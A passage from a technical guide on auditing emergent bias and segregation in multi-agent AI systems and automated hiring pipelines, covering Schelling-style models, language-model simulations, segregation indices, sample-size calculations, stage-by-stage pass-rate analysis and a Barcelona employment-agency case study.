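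The final pattern is a poor guide to the agents' preferences. In one of Schelling's runs, one kind was nearly twice as demanding as the other, but the two finished with similar ratios of like to unlike neighbours, 2.5 to 1 and 2 to 1. Each pair of unlike neighbours counts towards both kinds' ratios, so when one kind separates, the other does too. In another run, the agents wanted three neighbours of their own kind and didn't care how many of the other kind they had, but just over 75% of their neighbours were like them at the end.

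### Preferences that ought to favour mixing

Segregation can emerge even when only one group prefers neighbours of its own race. *A Dynamic Model of Residential Segregation* (Zhang, 2004) adds rents to the grid. White residents slightly prefer white neighbours, black residents have no preference, everyone earns the same, and rent rises with the number of occupied homes nearby. White residents will pay extra to live near one another. Black residents could afford those areas too but have no reason to pay the premium, so they take the cheaper homes. Zhang proved that if few homes are vacant and agents only rarely make moves that leave them worse off, the system is segregated most of the time in the long run. An auditor who tested only the black residents would find no preference, even though they end up as separated as the white residents.

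Agents can also segregate when they would all most like an exactly even mix. In *Segregation That No One Seeks*, Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2010) gave agents a preference for being in the minority, and these agents still tended to segregate as long as they cared about the make-up of their wider community. Not every preference for mixing leads to segregation. When Schelling's agents also set an upper limit on like neighbours, the minority spread out in lines instead of clustering. In *Limit Sets for Natural Extensions of Schelling's Segregation Model* (2010), agents who prefer integrated neighbourhoods form a tiled pattern. The outcome depends on whether agents like company of their own kind, how they rank the available mixtures, and how far around them they look.

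Making agents more tolerant does not always reduce segregation. In a second model from Schelling's 1969 paper, everyone in a district counts as a neighbour and people differ in their tolerance. Suppose 100 people from each group might live there. The most tolerant accept up to two people from the other group for each one of their own, the least tolerant accept none, and the rest are spread evenly between. The only stable outcome is a district with one group in it, and which group that is depends on the starting numbers and how fast people move. But if the least tolerant 60 in each group refuse to live with anyone from the other group, the remaining 40 from each can live together. Even the least tolerant of those 40 accepts a ratio of 1.2 to 1, and the actual ratio is 1 to 1. The mixture is stable because neither group has enough willing entrants to overwhelm the other.

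Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2013), in *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation*, proved that the neighbour-by-neighbour model also has cases where more intolerance almost certainly produces less segregation. They credit Brandt, Immorlica, Kamath and Kleinberg with the first rigorous analysis of the original rules, for one set of parameters. Earlier proofs, including Zhang's, concerned modified versions. According to *Limit Sets for Natural Extensions of Schelling's Segregation Model*, the striking separation seen in very small simulated cities does not persist in realistically large ones, although many writers assumed it would.

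### Agents that learn whom to trust

AI agents in a shared system seldom relocate as households do, but they can learn whose messages to believe. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated agents that hold yes-or-no opinions on a common list of issues. Each agent also tracks how much it distrusts every other agent. At each step, a randomly chosen agent tells another its opinion on an issue, and the receiver updates its own opinion and its distrust of the sender.

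Two numbers drive the update. The first, h_w, is positive if the receiver agrees with the message and negative if it disagrees, and its size reflects the receiver's confidence. The second, h_μ, is positive if the receiver distrusts the sender and negative if it trusts the sender. The change in distrust is proportional to

F_μ = (1 − 2Φ(h_w)) × g(h_μ) / Z, where Z = Φ(h_w) + Φ(h_μ) − 2Φ(h_w)Φ(h_μ)

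Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution and g is its density. Z is the probability the receiver would have given to hearing this message from this sender, so surprising messages have a low Z. The formula for the change in opinion, F_w, is the same with h_w and h_μ swapped.

The receiver therefore moves towards the opinions of senders it trusts and away from those of senders it distrusts. Its trust in a sender grows when they agree and shrinks when they disagree. When a trusted sender contradicts the receiver, either the receiver's opinion or its trust in the sender changes more, whichever is held less firmly. For example, with a weak opinion (h_w = −0.5) and strong trust (h_μ = −1.5), F_w is 0.91 and F_μ is 0.15, so the receiver mostly changes its opinion and keeps most of its trust.

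Caticha and colleagues then gave each agent a label, A or B, unrelated to the issues, and made a fraction f_b of the agents biased. A biased receiver adds b to h_w when the sender shares its label and subtracts b when the sender doesn't. Suppose a receiver mildly agrees (h_w = 0.5) with a sender it neither trusts nor distrusts (h_μ = 0). Without bias, F_μ is −0.31 and distrust falls. With b = 1, F_μ is −0.69 if the sender has the same label. If the labels differ, F_μ is +0.31, so the receiver comes to distrust the sender even though the two agree.

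Three averages over all pairs of agents, known as order parameters, describe the state of the population. They measure whether trust follows the label, whether opinion follows the label, and whether trust follows opinion. Each ranges from −1 to 1. For the first, the calculation multiplies a pair's mutual trust (from −1 to 1) by 1 if they share a label and by −1 if they don't, then averages over the pairs. Simulations of 100 agents, starting from random opinions and random trust, ended in four kinds of state:

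| State | Where it appears | Trust follows label | Opinion follows label | Trust follows opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring the other group | b negative, bias common | Negative | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Polarisation without discrimination | b or f_b near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Positive |
| Discrimination with aligned opinions | b positive, bias common | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Discrimination without aligned opinions | b strongly positive, many agents unbiased | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |

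In the first state, agents distrust their own group, which prevents stable camps from forming because three agents who all distrust one another can't be divided between two camps without putting two of them together. In the second, the population splits into two hostile camps, but chance differences at the start, rather than labels, determine who joins which. With bias, the camps divide by label instead. In the last state, agents trust their own group even though the two groups don't systematically disagree about anything, because the unbiased agents keep opinion split in a way unrelated to the labels.

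The strength and the spread of bias have separate effects. The opinion–label measure reached 0.597 when every agent had a bias of b = 0.5, but only 0.033 when half of the agents had b = 1 and the rest had none. The average bias per agent is 0.5 in both cases, so an auditor who tested agents one at a time and reported only the average couldn't tell the two populations apart.

Caticha and colleagues checked the update rule against a language model, gpt-5.6-luna, in two experiments. In the first, the model read six invented historical records and said which of two invented things they favoured. The researchers also told it how many of 20 earlier questions another analyst had answered correctly. They then added contrary records until the model reversed its answer, once with the analyst silent and once after the analyst stated a conclusion. The difference between the two counts measured how far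 the statement shifted the model's opinion. Across 550 measurements, the shift went in the predicted direction 94.7% of the time, and its rank correlation with F_w was 0.90.

The second experiment measured trust. The model held an opinion on a mild topic, such as whether difficulty is necessary in education, and saw what another agent had already said about it. It estimated the chance that the agent's judgement was sound, both before and after a new message. In 712 measurements, the change in this estimate had the predicted sign 86.0% of the time and a correlation of 0.85 with F_μ.

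These are good fits for a formula with one adjustable scale per experiment, but both experiments tested single updates by one model at a low reasoning setting, and neither used group labels. The populations that ended in the four states consisted of simple mathematical agents. Caticha and colleagues say the next step is to test populations of language agents.

### Language models on Schelling's grid

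Cheng and colleagues put language models directly into Schelling's model. They asked five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate how willing a resident would be to move or stay, given the share of neighbours from the resident's own group. The groups were young and old, male and female, white and black (which Claude refused to rate), and theist and atheist. They averaged ten ratings for each situation and used the averages in place of Schelling's fixed threshold. Every model produced substantial segregation, including those with low scores on existing bias tests.

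They also varied how many residents followed GPT-4o's advice, while the rest moved or stayed at random. Segregation was highest when everyone followed the advice. It fell back to about the starting level when 60% decided at random, which suggests a tipping point at 40% of residents using the model. That figure depends on the other residents deciding at random, which real people who ignore an AI system don't do when they choose their homes. Some have group preferences of their own.

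The result also depends on the prompt, which told the models to judge only by the demographic mix because they otherwise brought in other reasons. Two looser prompts produced essentially random answers and no meaningful segregation. The result therefore shows what happens when a model must decide by group, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a model would do so unprompted. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) provides some evidence of homophily, the tendency to connect with similar others, in a freer setting, social networks of language-model agents.

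The undated manuscript *Social Context Matters* kept the grid fixed and changed how the groups were described. The agents ran on the model Qwen2.5-coder:32B. The final share of same-group neighbours was 0.54 for high-income and working-class households, 0.68 for red and blue teams, 0.82 both for white and black families and for Asian and Hispanic families, and 0.93 for liberals and conservatives. The prompts also differed in what they told agents to consider, and the political one mentioned shared values and comfort with neighbours of other views. The numbers also need caution because the manuscript describes 50 agents but reports that an average of 61.6 had no neighbour from the other group in the political case.

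Two further experiments examined whether using a language model changes the simulation. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the rule with a language model and kept a threshold of three-eighths. When agents saw only the neighbour counts, everyone was satisfied by step 12. Adding moving costs and patience to the prompt delayed the same segregated result until step 18. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) put one language-model agent into a population of roughly 320 that followed the ordinary rule, and the overall dynamics didn't change. The agent only had to count similar neighbours, but some of the smaller models tested failed to do so.

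### Using these models in an audit

An auditor can calculate segregation indices for any system in which it is clear who counts as a neighbour. Two AI agents might be neighbours if they exchange messages, and two customers might be neighbours if the system sends them to the same team. *Social Context Matters* uses six measures adapted from work by Pancs and Vriend. The first four below are the most useful. The fifth, the dissimilarity index, is common in studies of real cities.

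| Index | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Like-neighbour share | Same-group neighbour pairs divided by all neighbour pairs | Regular patterns |
| Isolation | Number of agents with no neighbour from the other group | Whether an agent has any neighbours at all |
| Clusters | Number of connected same-group regions | The size of each region |
| Distance | Average number of steps to the nearest member of the other group | Who is next to whom within mixed areas |
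| Dissimilarity | For each unit, the gap between its share of all X and its share of all Y; add the gaps and halve the total | Separation inside a unit |

Suppose a system has two teams. It sends 80 of 100 customers from X to the first team and 20 to the second, but sends 30 of 100 customers from Y to the first and 70 to the second. The shares differ by 0.5 on each team, and dissimilarity is half the sum of those gaps, or 0.5. It would be 0 if customers from X and Y were split in the same proportions, and 1 if they were completely separated. *Social Context Matters* cites a black–white dissimilarity of about 0.59 for US cities in 2010.

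No single index is enough to measure segregation. Schelling noted that a board tiled with 2 × 2 blocks of each kind has the same like-neighbour share as a random one. The auditor should also calculate each index for random placements of the same agents, because some isolation occurs by chance. If 25 agents from each group were placed at random on a 15 × 15 grid, the dimensions given in *Social Context Matters*, about 20 of the 50 would have no neighbour from the other group.

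Caticha and colleagues' trust measure needs a similar correction when groups differ in size. If 90 of 100 agents have label A and everyone fully trusts everyone, the measure is 0.64 even though nobody discriminates, because most pairs share a label. Comparing average trust within groups to average trust between groups avoids the problem.

A simulation should vary both the share of biased agents and the strength of their bias, since populations with the same average bias can end in different states. It should also start from more than one arrangement. In Schelling's model, complete segregation is stable whenever nobody will be the first to enter an area dominated by the other group. A system that stays mixed when it starts mixed may therefore stay segregated when it starts segregated, even after its owner has removed whatever separated the groups. The number of agents should be close to the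 number in the real system. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can magnify, create or overturn biases, and that these effects change unevenly with group size.

A run should continue until the indices stop changing, then for the same length of time again. Caticha and colleagues let each agent hear from every other agent 500 times on average. Doubling this changed their measures by at most 3.4% at the points they checked. They also extended some runs of the fourth state to a million messages per pair, and opinions still didn't line up with the labels. Some systems never settle, such as the income groups in *Social Context Matters*. For these, the auditor should report an average over a period instead of a final value. One run is never enough, because chance and the order of moves affect the result. Blando and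 colleagues recommend choosing the number of runs based on the precision required and reporting a confidence interval.

Even a careful simulation can't establish that a deployed system discriminates. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) notes that Schelling's model proves preferences alone could segregate a city, but not that they did so in any real one. An online notebook, *The Schelling Model* (2012), praises the model's beauty but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and economic inequality, and accepted that both might be more important concerns than individual choice. The same final pattern can come from one group's preference, both groups' preferences, prices or deliberate exclusion. To identify the cause in a deployed system, an auditor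 needs that system's records of who interacted with whom and what each component did, and preferably a trial in which the group labels are hidden or swapped.

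## Setting the system's boundary, the outcome and the sample

An auditor who starts with whatever data are available will usually test only one component. A safer order is to map the system, then choose the outcome, groups and measure, and then decide how many people to sample and what access to request. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for auditing decisions about people in different places, such as credit and insurance decisions. It requires a regulator to declare who counts as comparable, and what a fair system may look like, before anyone examines the outcomes. Otherwise someone could adjust those choices to get the verdict they want. For the same reason, an auditor of an interacting system should record the choices below in a dated plan.

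### List the components

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that a deployed model usually belongs to a pipeline of data collection, infrastructure and later decisions, and may exchange data with other automated systems. An auditor should include a component if changing it could change somebody's result, even if the component never accepts or rejects anyone. A CV parser, for example, only extracts skills and dates, but an agent can't credit an applicant with a skill that the parser missed.

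The table below fills in the hiring example with some invented details.

| Decision | Input population | Owner | Log | Auditor's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the job advertisement | Visitors to a job site | Advertising platform | Views per campaign | Summary figures |
| Which facts the parser extracts | 2,000 applications | Vendor 1 | Original and parsed CVs | Can rerun |
| Whether agent A passes the applicant | 2,000 parsed applications | Employer | Score, decision, model version | Can rerun |
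| Whether agent B passes the applicant | 1,000 people whom A passed | Vendor 2 | Decision only | Can submit cases |
| Whom the recruiter chooses | 550 people whom both agents passed | Employer | Notes and decision | Can read the log |
| Pay, hours and start date | People chosen for an offer | Personnel department | Offer letters | Can read the log |

The input column shows whom each component's records cover. The owner column shows whom to ask for data and who would have to make a repair. The auditor should also check the hand-offs by comparing the number of people each component passes on with the number the next one receives. If A passed 1,000 people but B's log contains 985, something removed 15, perhaps a file transfer that drops incomplete records. Whatever removed them needs its own row.

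Deciding where the list should begin can be hard. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, note that an employer can discourage some people from applying, which the pass rates of those who do apply won't reveal. An employer that recruits widely from a disadvantaged group can have the opposite problem, because the extra applicants may lower the group's pass rate.

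Some tools have no applicants. Raghavan and Kim give the example of an algorithm that searches a platform's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter. Suppose it recommends eight people from group X and two from group Y. The impact ratio is 0.25 if the pool is every profile on the platform, with 5,000 from each group. It rises to 0.80 if the pool is only the people qualified for the job, 800 from X and 250 from Y, because the selection rates are then 1% and 0.8%. The auditor should report both ratios if the search could be at fault, and must say which pool the verdict is based on.

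### Choose the outcome

Suppose 1,000 people from group X and 1,000 from group Y all apply to the same two employers, and each employer makes offers to 200 people from each group. In X, 100 people get offers from both employers, but in Y only 20 do. Most of the offers to Y are for night shifts, which applicants with young children can't accept.

| Outcome | X (of 1,000) | Y (of 1,000) | Impact ratio | Worse-off group |
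|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer from the first employer | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | Neither |
| At least one offer | 300 | 380 | 0.79 | X |
| At least one offer on workable terms | 270 | 190 | 0.70 | Y |

All three rows describe the same decisions, yet an auditor could report no gap, a gap against X or a gap against Y. The auditor therefore needs a reason for choosing a row that doesn't depend on the numbers. An employer auditing itself is responsible for its own offers and their terms, so it should count its own workable offers. A regulator studying access to jobs across a city should count people with at least one workable offer, which requires matching each person's records across employers. In both cases the plan should define "workable", for example by hours, pay and travelling time.

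Dwork and Ilvento write that getting at least one acceptance is arguably what matters most for jobs, home loans and university places, although a second job offer can help someone negotiate a better salary. When a positive result is harmful, such as a fraud flag, the auditor should count the people who were never flagged.

### Choose the groups

The auditor should start with the groups that the law protects and their combinations, then use the component table to identify the people each component favours, avoids or targets. In the hiring example, agent A prefers unbroken careers, so the auditor should add people with career breaks as a group. If other advertisers bid heavily for new parents, the auditor should add new parents too, because a parity test by sex can miss disparities that affect them.

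Location needs a separate decision because it can carry information about race and class. Jafta and colleagues accept that a home in a rainy, flood-prone area may cost more to insure than one in a desert, but not that someone should get a lower credit score for living in a poor neighbourhood. Under their protocol, the regulator therefore states how much regional variation a fair system may show. In their simulated cities, an audit that allowed for no legitimate regional variation flagged 15.9% of fair systems, although it was designed to flag only 5%. An audit that allows for any regional pattern will miss discrimination that varies by region.

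Each added combination makes the groups smaller. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the smallest group in which a test could establish a disadvantage. If a system rejects 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 people, and a group of exactly 35 is enough only if the system rejected all of them. That would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time, which is the usual limit for one side of a 5% test. An auditor should report a smaller group as too small to test, not as free of a gap.

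Records often don't show who belongs to which group, because applicants left the question blank or the employer may not ask it. If only some answers are missing, the auditor can calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose the company in the hiring example knows the group of 1,800 applicants and interviewed 360 of 900 from X and 135 of 900 from Y. It also interviewed 55 of the 200 people who didn't answer. If all 55 were from Y and the other 145 from X, the impact ratio would be 0.58. If all 55 were from X and the other 145 from Y, it would be 0.30. Y is worse off in both cases, so the missing answers can't change the conclusion.

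If every answer is missing, the auditor may have to guess membership from names or addresses, and wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. If the guesses were right for 80% of each group and the errors were unrelated to the decisions, the interview rates of 40% and 15% in the original example would appear as 35% and 20%, and the measured ratio would be 0.57 instead of 0.375.

### Choose the measure

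| Measure | What the auditor compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | One selection rate divided by another | The size of the gap in people, and whether decisions were accurate |
| Difference in rates | One selection rate minus another | How large the gap is relative to a low selection rate |
| Error-rate gap | Selection rates among qualified people | People whose qualification nobody observed |
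| Paired cases | Results for two copies of a case with different group markers | Unequal effects of everything except the marker |

The impact ratio and the difference in rates can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, one process hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants, and another hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, but a gap of only half a percentage point. The second has a ratio of 0.81 and a gap of 17 points. Auditors should report both measures.

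Neither measure requires a record of who was suitable for the job. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) gives this as a reason New York City's audit law relies on the impact ratio, but adds that equal ratios don't show that a model evaluates qualifications accurately. Raghavan and Kim observe that a model that chose people at random would pass any test of equal selection rates.

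An error-rate gap takes accuracy into account. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the difference in true positive rates, which is zero under equal opportunity. An employer seldom has the necessary data on the people it rejected, but a developer can calculate the gap before deployment from data on past employees, provided those data are fair. If managers gave one group unfairly poor reviews, a model that copies the reviews will look accurate for both groups. Comparing selection rates can still reveal the disparity, because they are calculated without the reviews.

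All these measures can mislead if a component produces a ranking that the auditor reduces to pass or fail. Suppose an agent passes 100 people from each group, and the recruiter interviews only the 40 it ranked highest. Those 40 might include 35 people from X, although the agent's impact ratio is 1.00. The auditor should measure the output in the form the next component uses.

Paired cases differ only in a group marker, usually a name. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, each under names associated with six combinations of race and gender. Any consistent difference in the results must come from the name, but a name also suggests social class, so an auditor can't attribute the difference to race alone.

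Paired cases can miss an emergent disparity entirely. In the hiring example, changing the name on a CV leaves any career break in place, so both copies would get the same result. A paired test would show no gap while the company interviewed 40% of X and 15% of Y. An auditor can use paired cases to test for a direct response to a marker, but also needs to measure the system outcome on real or realistic applicants.

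### Calculate the sample size

A power calculation gives the number of people needed to detect a gap of a given size. For two groups of equal size, the standard approximation for the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 10% and 7.5%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.090 + 0.069) / 0.000625, or about 2,000 people per group.

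The same impact ratio takes many more people to detect in a selective process:

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 30% | 0.75 | 350 |
| 10% and 7.5% | 0.75 | 2,000 |
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.75 | 10,800 |

These people must reach the stage that the auditor is testing. If two earlier screens each pass half of the people who reach them, only a quarter arrive, so about 8,000 people per group must enter the system. The number can be higher if the screens interact. In the hiring example, where 40% of X and 15% of Y pass both agents, the company would need 5,000 applicants from X and about 13,300 from Y to get 2,000 from each group to the recruiter. An auditor who planned for 8,000 from each would have only 1,200 people from Y at the final stage.

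A sample large enough to show a gap may still be too small to show that the impact ratio is below 0.8. Suppose the recruiter selects 200 of 2,000 people from X and 150 of 2,000 from Y. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points for the difference and from 0.61 to 0.92 for the ratio. These results are good evidence of a gap, but a true ratio of 0.85 could easily have produced them. If the true ratio is 0.75, an audit needs about 40,000 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out 0.8.

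*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) tests each position separately and counts adverse impact only if the ratio of selection rates is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. The gap is significant if the difference in rates is at least 1.96 times its standard error. A firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.67, but the difference is only 1.63 times its standard error, so the firm meets only the first condition. This doesn't show that the firm has no adverse impact, because a sample of 100 people per group has a low chance of detecting a gap of this size.

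Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable for small groups, so Ferrara and colleagues use them only when each group has at least 30 selections and 30 rejections. Otherwise, they first treat all combinations of rates as equally plausible, update this with the observed counts, simulate many possible gaps and take the middle 95% as the interval. On a dataset of criminal defendants, a fixed threshold of 10 percentage points flagged one small group in roughly half of 20 random splits of the data, while their method gave the same answer every time.

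A threshold that works for one population may also fail in another. Jafta and colleagues measured disparities between comparable people in simulated cities, and a threshold carried over from another city flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems as unfair. They then simulated what a fair system would produce in the audited city and used that as the benchmark, which reduced the false flags to between 3.4% and 6.2%. But the audit then detected only 22.4% of unfair systems, down from 27.4%, so a pass was weak evidence of fairness.

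### Analyse pairs and many groups

Paired cases need a paired test, such as McNemar's, which uses only the pairs in which the two copies got different results. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs. The system passes only the copy marked X in 50 pairs and only the copy marked Y in 30, and it treats the copies alike in the other 920. The test statistic is (50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0, which exceeds the critical value of 3.84 at the 5% significance level. If the system passed 500 copies marked X and 480 marked Y in total, an unpaired comparison of 50% with 48% would not come close to significance.

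Language models add another source of error because they can score the same case differently each time. When an audit covers six groups, the spread between the highest and lowest group scores should be compared with the spread of six runs on the same case. Morla and colleagues first compared it with the difference between only two runs. The spread between groups was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for a substantial disparity. But six random scores spread out more than two do, and with normally distributed noise and no bias, the expected ratio is 2.25.

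They shuffled the group labels within each set of six scores 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled group averages differed by as much as the real ones. After correction for multiple tests, four of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt showed a consistent group effect, all in hiring. In all four, names associated with white men had the lowest average score, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

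The correction matters because 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm when no gaps exist. The strictest common correction divides 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the sample of 2,000 per group would have to grow to about 3,800 to keep an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Morla and colleagues used the less demanding Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a threshold of 5% times its position divided by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the thresholds are 0.0025 for the smallest p-value, 0.005 for the next and so on. The method finds the last p-value that is no greater than its threshold, then flags that result and every one before it.

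The auditor should fix the list of tests in advance. Morla and colleagues changed which results they counted after seeing that some rested on overlapping data. They disclosed that four results survived under the new list and six under the original wording.

### Draw the sample independently

A company that chooses its own audit sample can make an unfair system look fair. Raghavan and Kim note that the company could add well-qualified people from the disadvantaged group, or submit so few cases that no gap reaches statistical significance. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) tested on seven datasets how far such manipulation could go, by searching for samples that had a high impact ratio but still passed seven statistical checks against the full data.

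| Dataset | True impact ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Manipulation was easy in the fraud data partly because positive cases were so rare that changing a few was enough. Larger samples left less room for it, but even a 20% sample could lift two of these systems to 0.80 or above. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that the auditor not let the company choose the sample and keep the right to see the full dataset or request more cases. In a system with several components, the auditor should sample people as they enter and follow them all the way through, because a sample of people who reached the recruiter leaves out everyone the agents rejected.

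### Decide what access is necessary

Vadlamani and colleagues describe the access that different auditors usually have. Outside researchers and users can only observe inputs and outputs, independent auditors working with the company get partial access, and internal teams can examine everything. For an interacting system, the level of access can determine which component gets the blame. In the hiring example, the same gap looks different at each level:

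| Access | What the auditor finds | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Final outputs | Impact ratio of 0.375 for interviews | A gap of unknown origin |
| Stage logs | Ratio of 1.00 at agent A and 0.375 at agent B | B is biased |
| Ability to rerun | Ratio of 1.00 for each agent on all applicants, 0.375 together | The gap is emergent |

The logs are misleading because they contain no decisions by B about the people A rejected. To establish that a gap is emergent, an auditor must therefore be able to rerun the components on a fixed population. A recruiter can't be rerun like a program, but the company can send the recruiter a random sample of rejected applicants without saying which ones the agents had rejected.

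When each query is expensive, the auditor can examine results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. This requires a sequential method, because repeating an ordinary 5% test after every batch would produce too many false alarms. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested whether the gap between men and women exceeded a tolerance of 5 percentage points. After each query, its method compares the best-fitting explanation with a gap above the tolerance to the best-fitting one with a gap within it. It stops when one fits the data sufficiently better than the other, and it uses at most 4,000 queries.

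They audited single models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The audit needed an average of 191 queries when the true gap in selection rates was 17.2 percentage points, and 2,349 when it was 9.2. With access to the model's raw scores, before they were converted into probabilities, these averages fell to 77 and 708. However, an audit of raw scores tests for a gap in average scores, which isn't the same as a gap in decisions.

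Stopping early also made the audit less reliable. For the 9.2-point gap, the sequential audit of decisions found the violation in 15 of 20 runs and was inconclusive in the other five, while an audit with a fixed sample of 4,000 found it every time. Results were worse for equal opportunity, where the auditor can use only people who truly earned more than $50,000. There, 80% of runs were inconclusive with a gap of 7.5 points and 70% with a gap of 8.2 points, and using raw scores didn't consistently help. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also don't claim exact error rates for their stopping rule. A sequential audit can therefore find large violations with a smaller sample, but an auditor who expects a result near the tolerance should plan to use the full sample.

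### Signs that the boundary is too narrow

Each of these signs is a reason to look for a missing component, add it to the table and recalculate the sample:

- The number of people leaving one stage differs from the number entering the next.
- The applicants' group mix differs sharply from that of qualified people in the area, which suggests that advertising or recruitment has already filtered them.
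- Every component passes on the full applicant pool, and so does the combination in a rerun, but the real outcomes still show a gap.
- Identical cases start getting different results although no listed component has changed and the difference exceeds normal variation between runs.
- A later stage uses scores, rankings or notes that the auditor recorded only as pass or fail.
- Staff can override a decision or reopen a case, but the log has no field for it.
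- Many people turn down offers or drop out between stages, and one group does so much more often.

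## Auditing a chain of decisions and finding where a gap enters

To audit a chain of decisions, the auditor first calculates each group's pass rate at every stage, which is the number of people who passed divided by the number who reached that stage. Dividing group Y's rate by group X's gives the ratio for the stage. The same calculation, using the number who entered the first stage and the number who passed the last, gives the end-to-end ratio. The table continues the hiring example with a recruiter who makes offers to 58 of the 550 applicants whom both agents passed.

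| Stage | Passed from X | Passed from Y | Y's rate divided by X's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Agent B | 400 of 500 (80%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.375 |
| Recruiter | 40 of 400 (10%) | 18 of 150 (12%) | 1.20 |
| Whole chain | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 0.45 |

Every row uses X's rate as the denominator so that the stage ratios multiply to give the ratio for the whole chain. An impact ratio would turn the recruiter's 1.20 into 0.83 and hide that this stage favours Y.

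Few applicants reach the later stages. In the hiring records used in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), an average job posting attracts 233 applicants, of whom about 36 pass the first screening, 7 get past the first interview and 2 receive offers. Two offers are too few to compare groups, so an auditor has to combine many postings. But opposite gaps in two kinds of job can cancel out in the combined data, so the auditor should repeat the table within strata, such as salary bands or types of job, and then for each year.

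An audit can compare quantities other than pass rates. *Making the Elite* (2022) traced an earnings gap between castes by comparing the salaries of the jobs that students were still in contention for after each stage of recruitment. The stages were, in order, applications, aptitude tests, group debates, personal interviews and offers. Almost all of the gap appeared at the offer stage. The earlier stages could also have produced a gap, since each typically removed about 35% of the jobs still open to a student.

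### A public employment agency in Barcelona

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment service, which finds candidates for employers through a commercial search platform called TalentClue. The data cover about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times. The process has seven stages, and the agency lacks important information about all of them:

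| Stage | What the agency lacks |
|---|---|
| 1. Employer submits a vacancy | A procedure for reviewing its requirements |
| 2. Agency assigns an analyst | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Analyst chooses search terms | A record of the terms |
| 4. TalentClue searches the profiles | The matching logic, and a record of which filters the analyst used (sex and age are both available) |
| 5. TalentClue returns the matches | A record of the people it left out |
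| 6. Analyst draws up a shortlist | Reasons for including or excluding anyone |
| 7. Employer interviews and hires | Systematic data on the results |

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. The shortlisting rates for different kinds of vacancy showed larger gaps:

| Vacancies | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's |
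|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Shortlisting favored men in some sectors and women in others. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the matched profiles but 14.6% of the shortlists, which implies an impact ratio of 0.46. In healthcare, their share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, which implies a ratio of 0.78 for men. The vacancies matched to women's profiles also had a minimum salary that was €1,147 lower on average than those matched to men's, and women trailed on this measure in 15 of 20 sectors.

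People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the data contained none of them. A stage ratio can't reveal this absence because it covers only people who reached the stage. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether older people had not registered, whether searches or employers' requirements had excluded them, or whether someone had removed them when cleaning the data.

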